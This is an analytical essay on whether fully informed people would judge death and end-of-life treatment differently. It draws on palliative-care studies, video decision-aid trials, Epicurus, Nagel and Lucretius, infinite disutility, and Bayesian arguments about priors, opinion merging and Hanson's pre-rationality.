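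Only 168 of the 585 patients admitted to the unit met the conditions for the study, according to *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* (1999), a commentary on the study. PsychiatryOnline reports that the researchers did not approach people who were too weak, ill or confused to take part. The largest changes also make the patients seem less stable than they were, because nobody can mark a feeling on a line very precisely, and the biggest of many differences will usually include some careless marks.

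Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, asked 107 hospital patients in Portugal and Spain to rate their will to live every day for 30 days. They fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings and sorted 104 patients into groups. The will to live stayed strong in 54 per cent, moderate in 17 per cent and weak in 4 per cent. It weakened in 22 per cent and grew stronger in 3 per cent. A straight line doesn't show daily swings, so a patient who alternated between hope and despair could count as steady. Patients completed only about 69 per cent of the questionnaires, and may well have skipped some on their worst days.

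The two studies are compatible. Many dying patients have a fairly constant will to live over weeks, and some of the same patients may have very bad hours. What a patient says during one of those hours is poor evidence of what she wants for the rest of her life.

This doesn't necessarily mean she is making a mistake during the bad hours. Suppose she is struggling for breath and no longer wants to live. If she believes the breathlessness will last when a drug would relieve it by the evening, her doctor can correct that false belief. If nothing will relieve it, she may be judging her situation accurately. Any treatment that later restored her will to live would have improved her situation, and her earlier wish was not necessarily irrational.

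Depression calls for particular care. *Sense of Dignity Drives Will to Live Among Terminally Ill Patients*, in The Hospitalist, describes a later study of 189 people with end-stage cancer. Chochinov and colleagues found that will to live was related to hopelessness, sense of dignity, feeling like a burden, depression and anxiety. Some of these feelings involve beliefs that may be false, such as a depressed man's certainty that he will never feel better and that his family would be relieved to lose him.

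Follow-up research on people who are not terminally ill shows that most who survive a suicidal crisis do not later die by suicide, and that the wish to die often fades with treatment, support and time. A change of mind doesn't by itself prove that the earlier wish was mistaken, since wishes can also change for the worse. The stronger reason for discounting the wish is that depression distorted the expectations behind it. When someone who is depressed wants to die, the people around them should therefore treat the wish as a sign that the person needs help straight away, and not as a settled preference.

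### Does information change what people choose?

If people's choices about the end of life depend on ignorance, better information should change some of them. *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia* (Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 200 people aged 65 or over at four clinics in Boston. An interviewer read everyone a description of advanced dementia, which leaves people unable to walk unaided, feed themselves or communicate understandably. Then 94 of them, chosen at random, watched a two-minute video of a woman with the condition. She doesn't respond when people try to talk to her, and others push her wheelchair and feed her puréed food.

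The researchers asked everyone what care they would want if they reached this state. The options were life-prolonging care, which included resuscitation and intensive care; limited care, which included antibiotics and going to hospital; and comfort care, which aims only to relieve symptoms.

| | Description only | Description and video |
|---|---|---|
| Chose comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Chose limited care | 19% | 9% |
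| Chose life-prolonging care | 14% | 4% |
| Average knowledge score afterwards, out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Changed their choice within six weeks | 29% | 6% |

The last row covers the 178 people the researchers managed to interview again. Nearly a third of those who had only heard the description changed their minds, so their first answers were not a reliable guide to what they wanted. Those who had seen the video knew more about dementia and were much more likely to give the same answer twice, as we would expect if the video had made their preferences better informed.

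The trial has several weaknesses. The interviewers knew who had seen the video, and one of them also made the follow-up calls. The two groups differed somewhat from the start, for example in how many people had known someone with dementia. The participants were choosing for an imaginary future in a research interview, and they might have chosen differently if their answers had gone into their medical records.

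It is also hard to tell why the video worked. It used the same narration as the spoken description, so it mainly made facts people had already heard more vivid. Sidgwick and Brandt would count this as an improvement, but a video can also frighten people. The greater stability doesn't rule out fear as the cause, since a frightening image can stay with someone for more than six weeks. Volandes and colleagues acknowledge that a video can be made to favour a particular view, and that they used only one video, which showed one white woman.

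One result supports the more favourable interpretation. Across the whole trial, people who were better at reading medical words were more likely to choose comfort care, even after the researchers allowed for who had seen the video. The video may have brought weaker readers closer to what they would have chosen if they had understood the description better. This evidence is only suggestive, because reading ability was correlated with education, health and race.

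A trial with patients who were already seriously ill had a similar result. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* summarises a 2016 study by El-Jawahri and colleagues of 246 people in hospital with advanced heart failure. Half heard a description of the possible goals of care, and the other half also watched a six-minute video and received a checklist. The video group knew more about their options, and 68 per cent of them said they would forgo attempts to restart their heart, against 35 per cent of the other group. These patients already had the disease they were deciding about, so not knowing what it was like can't be the whole explanation, but they may have known little about resuscitation.

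Information has had less effect when relatives decide. *Enhancing shared and surrogate decision making for people living with dementia* describes a 2017 trial by Hanson and colleagues with 302 nursing home residents and the family members who made decisions for them. Half of the relatives watched an 18-minute video about the goals of care and then met the staff. Three months later they rated communication slightly better than the other relatives did, at 6.0 against 5.6, but were no more likely to agree with the staff about the goals. By nine months, or the resident's death if that came sooner, 88 per cent felt they agreed with the staff, against 71 per cent of the others. Families and staff can therefore come to agree, though possibly on something the resident would not have wanted.

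*Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*, a 2025 systematic review, reports that video remains the most common kind of digital aid for these decisions. The videos it describes explain that advanced dementia is incurable and that people who have it can't communicate, walk or feed themselves. This is true and relevant, but it describes only what people lose, and that kind of information leads healthy people to undervalue life with other illnesses. A video about paralysis could correct for this by including interviews with paralysed people who enjoy their lives. People with advanced dementia can't give such interviews, so viewers have to judge how good or bad that life is from the patient's face and behaviour.

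## Would a fully informed person fear death less?

Suppose the patient who read the surgical record has corrected every mistake she made about dying and illness. She knows the risks of each treatment, what people write in their last weeks and how others live with her disease. She would still rather not die. The calculations about her operation gave death a value of 0, the bottom of her scale. In those calculations, she could be wrong about how likely she was to die, but not about how bad death would be for her. The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought that almost everyone is wrong about how bad death is for the person who dies.

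### Epicurus's argument

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus advises his reader to get used to the belief that death is nothing to us. He argues that good and evil require awareness, and that death ends all awareness. He adds that death is never present while we exist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) fills in the steps that Epicurus left out. Slightly condensed, its reconstruction has five premises:

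1. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful ones are bad for her in themselves.
2. Her death is not an experience.
3. Anything else is good or bad for her only if it causes her to have something that is good or bad in itself.
4. Her death ends her existence, so it doesn't cause her to have any experiences.
5. Nothing is good or bad for her except in itself or through its effects.

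The first two premises imply that death isn't bad in itself. The first, third and fourth imply that it isn't bad through its effects either. The fifth rules out any other way for it to be bad, so death isn't bad for the person who dies. Epicurus concludes that the fear of death is groundless, because it is pain at expecting something that causes no distress when it is present.

Epicurus's argument is about being dead, so the patient may still reasonably dread dying, which can hurt. Epicurus also doesn't tell anyone to be indifferent to life. He says a wise person wants the most pleasant life rather than the longest, just as they choose the most pleasant food over the largest portion.

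In *De Rerum Natura* (1916 translation), the Roman poet Lucretius describes a man who is upset that animals or flames will consume his corpse. The man says he will feel nothing, but Lucretius thinks he secretly pictures himself standing beside the body and suffering what happens to it. If so, part of his fear rests on a factual mistake, and he would lose that part if he fully took in what he claims to believe.

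Nagel (1970), in *Death*, doubts that a mistake of this kind explains the fear in general. Nobody can imagine complete unconsciousness from the inside, yet people who are afraid of death don't usually mind being unconscious. Our patient might fear dying on the operating table but not mind the anaesthetic.

Lucretius also compares death with the time before birth. People who had not yet been born when Carthage's armies threatened Rome felt no distress. He calls the time before our birth a mirror of the time after our death, and asks what anyone can see in it that is horrible. Since nobody minds not having existed before they were born, he sees no reason to mind not existing after death.

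### What death takes away

Nagel agrees that being dead isn't unpleasant. If it were, Shakespeare would have suffered more than Proust, because he has been dead longer. Nagel thinks death is bad because it deprives people of the life they would otherwise have had.

This reply rejects the third premise, on which only the experiences an event causes matter, and not those it prevents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the mistake with anaesthesia. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it spares her pain, whether or not it brings her any pleasure. Being unconscious during a joyful occasion would be bad for her, although she would feel nothing.

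Nagel also attacks the first premise. A man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back seems unfortunate even if he never finds out. Nagel's other example is an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. He doesn't mind his condition, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. Most people would still think something terrible had happened to him, because they compare his life with the one he could have been living.

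According to Rebello (*Living in the Shadow of Death*, 2019), most philosophers who write on the subject accept some version of the deprivation view. To apply it, we compare a person's actual life with the whole life she would have had if she had not died when she did. Suppose a car hits and kills a woman of 40. If she would otherwise have lived happily to 80, she lost forty good years. If an undetected aneurysm would have killed her a week later, she lost a week. Rebello warns that claims about what would have happened otherwise are notoriously vague. If the car had not killed her, it might have missed her or only broken her leg, and the size of her loss depends on which of these we compare with her death.

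An Epicurean can ask when the woman is worse off, since she had lost nothing while she was alive and didn't exist afterwards. Nagel replies that some facts about people aren't true at any particular time, such as the fact that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV.

Rebello argues against the Epicurean that if nobody is ever worse off for dying, nobody has a self-interested reason to prolong her life. Our patient could then want surgery to relieve her symptoms or for her family's sake, but not because it would give her more years. Epicurus could answer that she wants the pleasure those years would contain. But if that pleasure is a good reason to have the operation, it is hard to see how she would lose nothing by missing it.

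### The time before birth

If dying at 40 was bad for the woman because she missed good years, Lucretius can ask why nobody regrets the years she missed by not being born earlier. Nagel's first answer is that she didn't miss those earlier years. She could have lived past 40, but she couldn't have been born much earlier, because anyone born decades before her would have been someone else.

In a footnote, Nagel admits that this answer troubles him. He describes Robert Nozick's fantasy in which people develop from spores that have existed for ages, and someone discovers how to make the spores hatch early. A person who hatched late would then have missed thousands of years. Nagel thinks she might regret this, but would not feel about it as many people feel about death. He concludes that the deprivation view leaves something out, and suspects that the explanation lies in our different attitudes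 to the past and the future.

Derek Parfit gave a well-known example of how people mind future pain more than past pain. A patient wakes in hospital and can't remember whether she had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. She hopes she had the ten hours yesterday, although her life would then contain more pain. Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer extend the idea to pleasure. People care much more about good experiences still to come than about ones they might have had in the past, so an early death takes away something they care about and a late birth does not.

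This explains why people have the two attitudes without showing that either is right. If a perfectly rational person were neutral between past and future, she would have to feel the same about the time before her birth and the time after her death. Lucretius assumes that she would stop minding the time after her death, but it would be just as consistent for her to start regretting the time before her birth.

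### Preferring life without fearing death

The economist Ken Binmore has used the methods of economics to defend Epicurus. These methods make part of Epicurus's position easier to accept because they separate what a person chooses from what she feels. If we added 5 to each of the patient's utilities, so that death scored 5 instead of 0, the utilities would represent the same choices. The zero meant only that she ranked death below the other two outcomes, so she can pay for a better surgeon without believing that being dead is unpleasant.

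She would also make the same choices whether or not she lay awake in terror the night before. Once she has allowed for the risk of dying, the terror doesn't protect her any further, and it makes the night worse. So she has a good reason to want to be rid of it, even if it isn't based on a mistake.

A defence like this saves Epicurus's advice about fear but gives up some of his argument. A patient who prefers thirty more good years to death treats those years as worth having, which is most of what Nagel needs. Since economists infer utilities from choices, we can't use their method to judge whether sadness or dread is a fitting response to losing those years.

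### Reasons to go on, and how long they last

Bernard Williams explains a person's wish to live by what she wants to do with her life. Someone who wants her toothache treated wants this only on the assumption that she will be alive, so the desire gives her no reason to stay alive. A wish to bring up her children or finish a novel does give her a reason, because she has to live to satisfy it. Williams calls such wishes "categorical desires", and Cochrane's *Fear of Death and the Will to Live* treats the will to live as their sum. While a person has them, she has a reason to avoid death whether or not she would experience the loss.

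Information can correct some categorical desires. Nagel describes a man who cheerfully wastes his life looking for a way to communicate with asparagus plants. If he wanted to go on living mainly to finish this work, he would lose his main reason to live once he learned that the plants have nothing to communicate. But a parent's wish to see her children grow up usually doesn't rest on such an error.

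Williams also argued that nobody should want to live for ever. His example is the Czech writer Karel Čapek's character Elina Makropulos, who has used a secret formula to live for more than 300 years. In Fileva's retelling in *Should we want to die?*, she has become apathetic and laughs when someone burns the formula, although she still fears death. Williams thinks that human beings can't keep their present characters and stay attached to life for ever. Lucretius had similarly complained that all things are always the same and that living longer brings no new delight.

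Even if Williams is right, his argument is about endless life, so it gives nobody a reason to be content with 80 years. Fileva adds that people using life-extending treatments could stop taking them. Cochrane points out that accepting Williams's argument need not make anyone less afraid, because a person could dread both death and endless boredom. How soon a healthy person would run out of interests is a factual question, but there is no evidence yet because nobody has lived long enough.

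### What more information would leave in place

Some of these disputes are about facts, such as whether there is an afterlife, or how much longer a person who died at 40 would otherwise have lived, at least if we specify clearly enough what "otherwise" means. Anyone who is wrong about these facts may have an uninformed fear of death, or an uninformed lack of it. One man might be calm only because he expects to see his dead wife again, and another might be terrified only because he expects to be punished.

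Other disputes would continue after everyone had the facts. Suppose Clara and Dora both know that there is no afterlife and that each will have thirty more good years if her operation succeeds. Clara thinks it would be terrible to miss those years. Dora would enjoy them, but thinks that missing them couldn't be bad for her, since she would never know. They differ only in their attitudes, so on Harsanyi's model Clara's fear and Dora's calm both count as informed.

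Epicurus might reply that Clara has reasoned badly, and Harsanyi's model does correct bad reasoning. But she can reject Epicurus's argument without making a logical error. She can deny that only experiences are good or bad in themselves, or that what an event prevents is irrelevant to how bad it is. A theorist also can't settle the dispute by including the right answer in what her ideal self knows. That would be circular, just as it would be to let Firth's ideal observer know moral facts.

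Brandt's method of repeated, vivid exposure could change Clara's fear itself. Epicurus recommended something similar when he told Menoeceus to practise his teachings day and night. Cochrane's account of the fear suggests how such practice might work. He thinks the fear needs a first-person thought, in which someone has an immediate sense of herself and imagines that self gone. Philosophers regularly discuss death in abstract terms for hours without feeling afraid. Cochrane knows of no experiments on this and asks readers to check it against their own experience.

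Brandt's kind of exposure would require Clara to picture the facts vividly, not just discuss them in the abstract. If her fear then faded, he would call it irrational. But exposure can also weaken an accurate fear. A roofer who has worked at a height for twenty years may hardly notice it, although a fall would hurt him as badly as on his first day. Clara might likewise lose her fear while still believing, perhaps correctly, that she had a great deal to lose.

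Cochrane considers avoiding the frightening thought only a temporary relief. It may leave a person convinced that her death is a catastrophe, and it may feel like a refusal to face death. His main proposal is that people can encourage the will to live's natural tendency to decline as death approaches. This would reduce the fear by reducing the desire behind it, without showing that either was a mistake. The proposal would need careful limits, because when depression weakens someone's will to live, she needs help, not encouragement to give it up.

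### Do people accept death too readily?

Linden, in *A Philosopher's Case Against Death*, thinks that people who accept death are mistaken, rather than those who fear it. He reports a poll by the writer David Ewing Duncan, who asked audiences at his biotechnology talks around the United States how long they would like to live. They could assume breakthroughs in anti-ageing medicine. Of 30,000 people, about 60 per cent chose 80 years, 30 per cent chose 120, nearly 10 per cent chose 150 and fewer than 1 per cent chose to live for ever.

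Linden compares this with a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, in which 69 per cent of Americans gave an ideal age between 78 and 100. The average was about 90, and only 8 per cent wanted to live beyond 100. Most of his students were also content with a natural lifespan. At first he suspected they were pretending, to comfort themselves and each other, but they insisted they meant it. Many of those he pressed were agnostics who didn't appeal to heaven.

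He came to believe that they had absorbed what he calls the Wise View, that death after a full life is nothing to object to. He finds it in Socrates, the Buddha and the Stoics, and in stories from *Gilgamesh* to *Harry Potter* in which seeking immortality always ends badly. He complains that psychologists treat acceptance as the healthy response and fear as a disorder. Linden thinks the Wise View is false, and that people's actions already show how much they want youth and life. Fileva accuses people of rationalising more directly. She suspects that contentment with present lifespans is an adaptive preference, because people who can't have longer lives tell themselves that the lives they have are best.

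The polls are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Duncan's audiences had chosen to attend talks on biotechnology, so they may not have been typical. He offered only four answers, so someone who wanted 95 years had to choose 80 or 120. More importantly, a person can imagine a medical breakthrough without imagining that she would be fit at 110. In the Greek myth of Tithonus, which Linden retells, Zeus makes a man immortal but lets him go on ageing until he is a babbling invalid. Anyone who pictured that old age would sensibly choose 80. Her answer would rest on an assumption about health. A pollster could test whether it did by asking again with good health guaranteed.

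A young person's answer may also be a poor guide to what she will want later. At 25, she might call 80 years plenty because 80 seems far away. If she were healthy at 80, she might want another year, and at 81 she might want another. We could take this as evidence that her earlier answer was uninformed or that her desires had changed. The same difficulty arose with patients who adapt to an illness.

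Some acceptance would probably survive all these questions. A woman might understand that she could be healthy at 150 and still think that 80 years were enough to do everything she wanted. Linden can show that her culture encouraged this view, but a belief with a cultural cause can still be true, and the wish to live longer has causes too. Fileva argues that if people found long life unattractive, nobody would worry that the treatments might be too expensive. That is a good reply to anyone who both dismisses long life and worries about the price, but the people who worry may not be the ones content with 80 years.

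Fileva's best argument is that people's idea of a long enough life depends on how long humans evolved to live. If we had evolved to live for thousands of years, like bristlecone pines, a life of that length would not seem greedy. If we had evolved to live for a few months, like many mice, a wish for 80 years might seem outrageous. Nagel similarly argues that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, which has never known vision, but that people already know the goods that death will take from them. He adds that if everyone were bound to die after six months of agony, the agony would be no less unpleasant for being inevitable.

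A defender of natural lifespans can answer that evolution also shaped the psychology with which people would face a much longer life, so the effects of extending life are unknown. Fileva accepts this as a reason for caution, but not as a reason to refuse the choice.

Sidgwick's prudent man, who stops longing for fine weather but still thinks it good, suggests how to tell sensible acceptance from rationalisation. A woman who says "I would like 150 healthy years, but I shan't get them, so I won't brood" has made no mistake. But if she says that the extra years would be worthless, and says so only because she can't have them, she has let her limited options determine what she judges to be good.

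### Refusing at any price

Some people express preferences about death or pain that no benefit could outweigh. A patient might say that she would never accept any risk of death, however small, for any reward. If we try to represent this by giving death a utility of minus infinity, her expected utility for an act with a probability p of killing her is

EU = p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × (utility if she survives) = −∞

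for any p greater than zero. An operation that kills 5 per cent of patients gets minus infinity, and so does one that kills 50 per cent. Refusing both gets the same, since her disease or a fall in the bathroom could also kill her. The person who cares most about staying alive therefore has no reason, by this calculation, to choose the safer operation.

She could avoid this result by always choosing the act with the lowest probability of death and using other considerations only to break ties. But then she would have to give up all her savings and every pleasure to reduce her risk by one in a billion. Hardly anyone lives like that, and even people who say they would take no risk of death drive to restaurants. Suppose a one-in-a-million risk of death is the most she would accept for a benefit worth 1 unit to her. The loss from death is then about a million units, which is very large but finite.

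Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, discusses a person who says he would not accept one second of torture for eternal bliss. If this means that torture is infinitely bad for him, a utilitarian who adds up everyone's utilities gets minus infinity whenever he is tortured, however much everyone else benefits. If another person had an infinite preference on the opposite side, the total would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

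However, the man's refusal need not imply an infinite preference. Suppose each further year of bliss adds less than the one before, so that even an eternity of it is worth only 1 to him, and a second of torture costs him 2. He will refuse the exchange, because its total value is 1 − 2, or −1. But if the bliss came with only a 10 per cent chance of the torture, the offer would be worth 1 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.8, and he should accept. To test whether his preference is infinite, we would have to offer him smaller and smaller chances of torture. Finite numbers would fail to represent his choices only if he refused every one of these offers.

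Tomasik considers whether such a man may be misinformed about how bad the torture would be, or may give too little weight to pleasures far in the future. Either would make his refusal an ordinary uninformed preference. But Tomasik accepts that the man might still refuse after hearing all this, and doesn't want to overrule him by claiming that his brain reacts less strongly to torture than he says. Tomasik proposes treating the preference as extremely strong but finite, so that only a vast amount of pleasure could outweigh it. He notes that few people say the reverse, that they would accept endless headaches and nausea for one second of bliss. He thinks this imbalance is some reason for utilitarians to give more weight to preventing suffering than to producing happiness.

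A large finite number correctly describes the preference of a man who would accept a small enough chance of torture, but it changes the preference of a man who would refuse any chance, however small. Tomasik's reason for the change is that one person should not dominate everyone else. This is an argument from fairness, and it doesn't show that the man is mistaken about torture. Somebody also has to choose the number. If sparing him would make 10,000 other people lose 1 unit each, the others prevail if the number is 5,000, and he prevails if it is 20,000.

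## Can evidence overcome beliefs that evolution and culture supplied?

The patient who refused surgery first estimated the death rate at 30 per cent. She changed her mind after seeing a record of 100 operations, because her prior was weak and counted for only 10 cases. Many beliefs about danger and death are much harder to shift, and people often hold them before they have any evidence. A child may inherit an anxious temperament, and her family may teach her that people go into hospital to die. Bayes' rule determines how she should revise those beliefs, but not which ones she should start with. If her upbringing still decided her preferences after she had seen all the evidence, updating would correct much less than the first patient's case suggested.

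### How shared evidence brings people together

Bayesians have a well-known reason to hope that starting beliefs stop mattering once people share enough evidence. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching the same coin, which lands heads 65 per cent of the time. The first has a Beta(1,8) prior and expects heads about 11 per cent of the time, while the second has a Beta(8,1) prior and expects 89 per cent. After 600 tosses, the first person's estimate has risen to about 63.5 per cent and the second's has fallen to about 64.7 per cent.

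The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. It covers any stream of observations, and it measures disagreement by the event on which two people are furthest apart:

d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

Nielsen and Stewart explain in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that the theorem applies when two people, with probabilities P and Q, learn from the same growing body of evidence that would eventually settle every question they are considering. If the second person doesn't rule out anything the first thinks possible, the first assigns probability 1 to the gap between P and Q shrinking towards zero. If neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, both expect to end up agreeing. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational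 Learning"*, summarise this condition as agreement about which events are possible.

The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two people gave in advance to everything observed so far. Whenever their predictions differ, the next observation raises or lowers this ratio. Blackwell and Dubins's condition ensures that the ratio eventually settles at some positive number. It couldn't settle if the two people went on making very different predictions, so their predictions must converge.

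Full agreement takes much longer than rough agreement. Before the first toss, the two coin-watchers gave some event probabilities that were 99 percentage points apart. After 600 tosses, they hardly differ about the next toss, but they are still about 23 points apart on whether the coin would land heads more than 64 per cent of the time in the long run.

The theorem is also weaker than it seems, because each person is certain of agreement only according to her own probabilities. According to QuantEcon, it doesn't strictly cover the simulation, because both people spread their probability smoothly over all possible biases and so give zero probability to a bias of exactly 65 per cent. Our patient is in the same position if the true death rate is exactly 5 per cent. But the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that the beliefs of people with priors like these converge whatever the true rate is,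 as long as it is fixed.

### A patient with a stronger prior

Neither theorem guarantees that people will agree soon enough to matter. Imagine another patient who also begins at 30 per cent but has the prior Beta(300,700). The same record of 5 deaths in 100 operations gives her Beta(305,795), with a mean of about 27.7 per cent. Accepting surgery is worth about 0.72 to her and refusing is worth 0.8, so she still refuses. If 5 per cent of patients go on dying, she needs to see n operations, where

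(300 + 0.05n) ÷ (1000 + n) < 0.2

This makes n about 670. If the operation is rare, her hospital may not perform that many in her lifetime.

If she had seen about a thousand operations and 300 deaths, her caution would be reasonable. But she may have picked up her conviction from a frightened grandmother who knew of two people who died. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in both cases because it depends only on how strong her prior is, not on where it came from.

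Harsanyi's 1977 definition assumes she knows the true death rate, so her true preference is to accept. Fumagalli instead relies on preferences that people can actually form. She could study the record calmly, update on it perfectly and still refuse, so on his approach what counts as good for her may still depend on her grandmother's fear.

A third patient gives zero probability to every death rate below 20 per cent. As she sees more operations, her estimate falls towards 20 per cent but never reaches it, so she always refuses. Her doctor thinks any rate is possible, and he can't expect her to agree with him if the true rate is low. But he hasn't ruled out anything that she thinks possible, so she satisfies Blackwell and Dubins's condition. She is therefore certain that enough evidence would persuade him of her view.

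No improved theorem will help her, because *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. We might want to call her irrational for violating it in the other direction. Nielsen and Stewart doubt that rationality requires the condition in general. With a continuous quantity such as a death rate, everyone has to give some possibilities zero probability, and no neutral set of probabilities determines which ones. They also point out that the condition has little to do with how close two opinions are. It fails if one person gives an event probability zero and the other one in a million, but it can hold when one says 1 per cent and the other 99. Still, the mathematics doesn't force the patient to rule out everything from 0 to 20 per cent, and it is hard to see what could justify doing so.

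### Evidence that people read differently

The second patient has a further problem if she doesn't fully trust the record. By her prior, the chance of exactly 5 deaths in 100 operations was about one in 700 million. Suppose she also thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the hospital fakes its records, and that a faked record would show exactly 5 deaths one time in ten. The chance of a fake record with 5 deaths is then one in 10,000, far greater than the chance of a genuine one. She will be almost certain the record is fake, and another 670 cases from the same hospital won't help.

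The first patient, with her Beta(3,7) prior, would have put the chance of a genuine record showing 5 deaths at about 0.6 per cent. If she were equally suspicious of the hospital, she would end up putting the chance that the record was fake at less than 2 per cent. A strong belief about the danger can therefore make someone distrust the evidence that would correct it, even if she started with no unusual distrust of doctors.

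Upbringing can also supply the distrust directly. In an example adapted from Nielsen and Stewart, two women both think an operation is 50 per cent likely to be safe. One grew up among people who trust doctors and is 90 per cent sure that the hospital is honest. The other grew up among people who don't, and is only 10 per cent sure. Both assume that an honest hospital announces the truth and a dishonest one announces the opposite. When the hospital says the operation is safe, the first woman becomes 90 per cent confident that it is safe, and the second becomes 90 per cent confident that it is unsafe.

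Nielsen and Stewart show that shared evidence drives two people further apart about a claim exactly when the more doubtful one thinks the evidence more likely if the claim is false, and the other thinks it more likely if the claim is true. They mention a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, in which people who disagreed about the death penalty read the same conflicting studies and came to disagree even more. This result doesn't by itself prove that anyone reasoned badly, because that depends on what the participants already believed about such studies. The two women might still move closer to agreement if they could check for themselves how earlier patients had fared, but not if each distrusted every source the other relied on.

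Some writers use the term "trapped prior" for a belief that survives because it changes how a person experiences the evidence against it. For example, a woman who is terrified of dogs might spend an hour with a friendly one, see each playful jump as an attack, and leave more convinced that dogs are dangerous.

The same thing could happen to our first patient, despite her weak prior. Suppose she reads about the 95 survivors and, because she expects disaster, takes 25 of them to be dying. She now counts 30 deaths in 100 operations, which gives her Beta(33,77). Her estimate is still 30 per cent, but she holds it as firmly as if she had seen 110 cases. Reading about more operations in the same way would only make her surer.

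This patient can reasonably use her prior to interpret an unclear report, but she makes a mistake when she then counts her interpretation as independent support for the prior. A perfect Bayesian wouldn't use the prior twice, so an idealised version of her would accept surgery. Idealisation doesn't help the patient with the Beta(300,700) prior in this way, because her updating was already perfect.

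It is uncertain how many phobias or political convictions work like this. If many do, Brandt's test of repeated, vivid exposure is less reliable than it looked. A woman who is afraid of dogs might lose her fear if she starts with photographs, but become more afraid if she is first locked in a room with a large dog. Whether her fear counted as rational would then depend on the order in which she faced the facts.

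On some questions, no evidence is available. Suppose the man who refuses blood is 90 per cent sure that a transfusion would keep him out of the afterlife, and his doctor gives this a probability of 1 per cent. Neither of them can observe anything in this life that is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false, so under Bayes' rule their probabilities stay at 90 and 1 per cent.

Similarly, someone may have grown up picturing death as lying awake in the dark for ever. Anaesthesia and brain injuries are some evidence that awareness needs a working brain. But a person who thinks that the soul works through the brain only during life would expect the same evidence. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply to such disagreements, because it assumes that the evidence would eventually settle them.

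### Hanson's argument about origins

If evidence can't move a belief, we can still ask where the belief came from. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson imagines someone who is convinced that fleas sing, and then learns that an experimenter altered her brain to give her odd beliefs. It would seem irrational for her to go on believing that fleas sing. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, written twelve years later, he says that a person who learned that a probe had randomly changed her prior would probably want to change it back. He thinks similar reasoning applies to genes and upbringing.

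Standard Bayesian models can't represent this reasoning. They treat everyone's prior as fixed and known to all, so nobody in the model can consider how likely she was to have a different one. Hanson therefore adds an imaginary earlier stage, at which a person doesn't yet know what the world is like or which priors she and everyone else will get. Her probabilities at this stage, called her pre-prior, represent what she now thinks about how people came to have their priors.

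Hanson then proposes a condition that he calls pre-rationality:

q(E given the priors that everyone received) = p(E)

Here q is the person's pre-prior, p is the prior she received and E is any event. Her prior must equal her pre-prior updated on the information that she and the others received those particular priors. The equation must hold for every combination of priors that people might have received, including the actual one.

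Hanson imagines that there is a gene for optimism or pessimism. Suppose two sisters each had an even chance of inheriting their mother's optimism or their father's pessimism. A woman with the pessimism gene starts out thinking that an operation has a 30 per cent chance of killing her, and a woman with the optimism gene starts at 10 per cent. The elder sister inherited pessimism and the younger inherited optimism. If the elder is pre-rational, her beliefs about a given operation must satisfy both of these equations:

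q(death given elder pessimistic, younger optimistic) = 0.3

q(death given elder optimistic, younger pessimistic) = 0.1

She would have to believe that the operation is three times as dangerous when she inherits pessimism. But according to Mendel's rules of inheritance, chance determined which gene she got, and that had nothing to do with surgery. The two probabilities must therefore be equal, so they can't be 0.3 and 0.1. If she accepts Mendel's rules, she can't be pre-rational while letting her prior depend on which gene she inherited.

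Keeping her prior would also commit her to an odd view of her sister. Hanson proves that, once a pre-rational person has taken her own prior into account, other people's priors give her no further information about any event. The elder sister would have to think that her own genes reflect the dangers of surgery and that her sister's don't, except to the extent that they match hers. The younger sister would have to think the reverse. In his later essay, Hanson summarises this attitude as the belief that "my prior had special origins".

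The argument still allows the sisters to disagree when they have different information, as they would if only the younger one had read the surgical record. To answer the objection that nobody knew any genetics before she had beliefs, Hanson gives a second version of his condition, which adds the same background knowledge to both sides of the equation.

Hanson extends the argument to culture. If children get their priors by copying the adults around them, we have little reason to think that some children are better than others at copying accurate priors. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, a short online summary, gives a religious upbringing as an example. According to the summary, the argument means that we should come to agree with the versions of ourselves who could have had different beliefs.

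For the man who refuses blood, this would mean agreeing with the person he would have become in the family next door. But he can reply that God arranged for him to grow up among people who know the truth. If so, his prior has a special origin, and he meets Hanson's condition without changing his beliefs. His doctor will think the man's birthplace was an accident. As the title of Hanson's paper implies, people who keep different priors must disagree about where those priors came from, as these two do. They now have to settle that question as well as the original one, and it may be just as hard.

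### Beliefs that everyone inherits

The case against the elder sister depended on comparing her with the younger one. We can't make that comparison if evolution gave everybody the same exaggerated fear, and there is a good reason it might have.

Natural selection depends on what animals do, which for a Bayesian depends on probabilities multiplied by utilities. Suppose that running from a rustle in the grass uses 1 unit of energy and that a snake bite is as bad as losing 100. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 per cent. An ancestor with an accurate belief about snakes and a strong fear of bites would run on the same occasions as one who exaggerated the danger and minded bites less. Selection wouldn't favour either one, because they behaved the same way, so a belief may have helped people to survive for thousands of generations without being accurate.

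Hanson's first corollary requires two priors to give an event the same probability if the event would be equally likely whichever of them a person had. The corollary is about a single person's prior, so it applies even if everyone else has the same one. It therefore covers shared fears, even though Hanson seems to allow them when he remarks that pre-rationality may be consistent with a prior that depends on the average genetic attitudes of the person's species.

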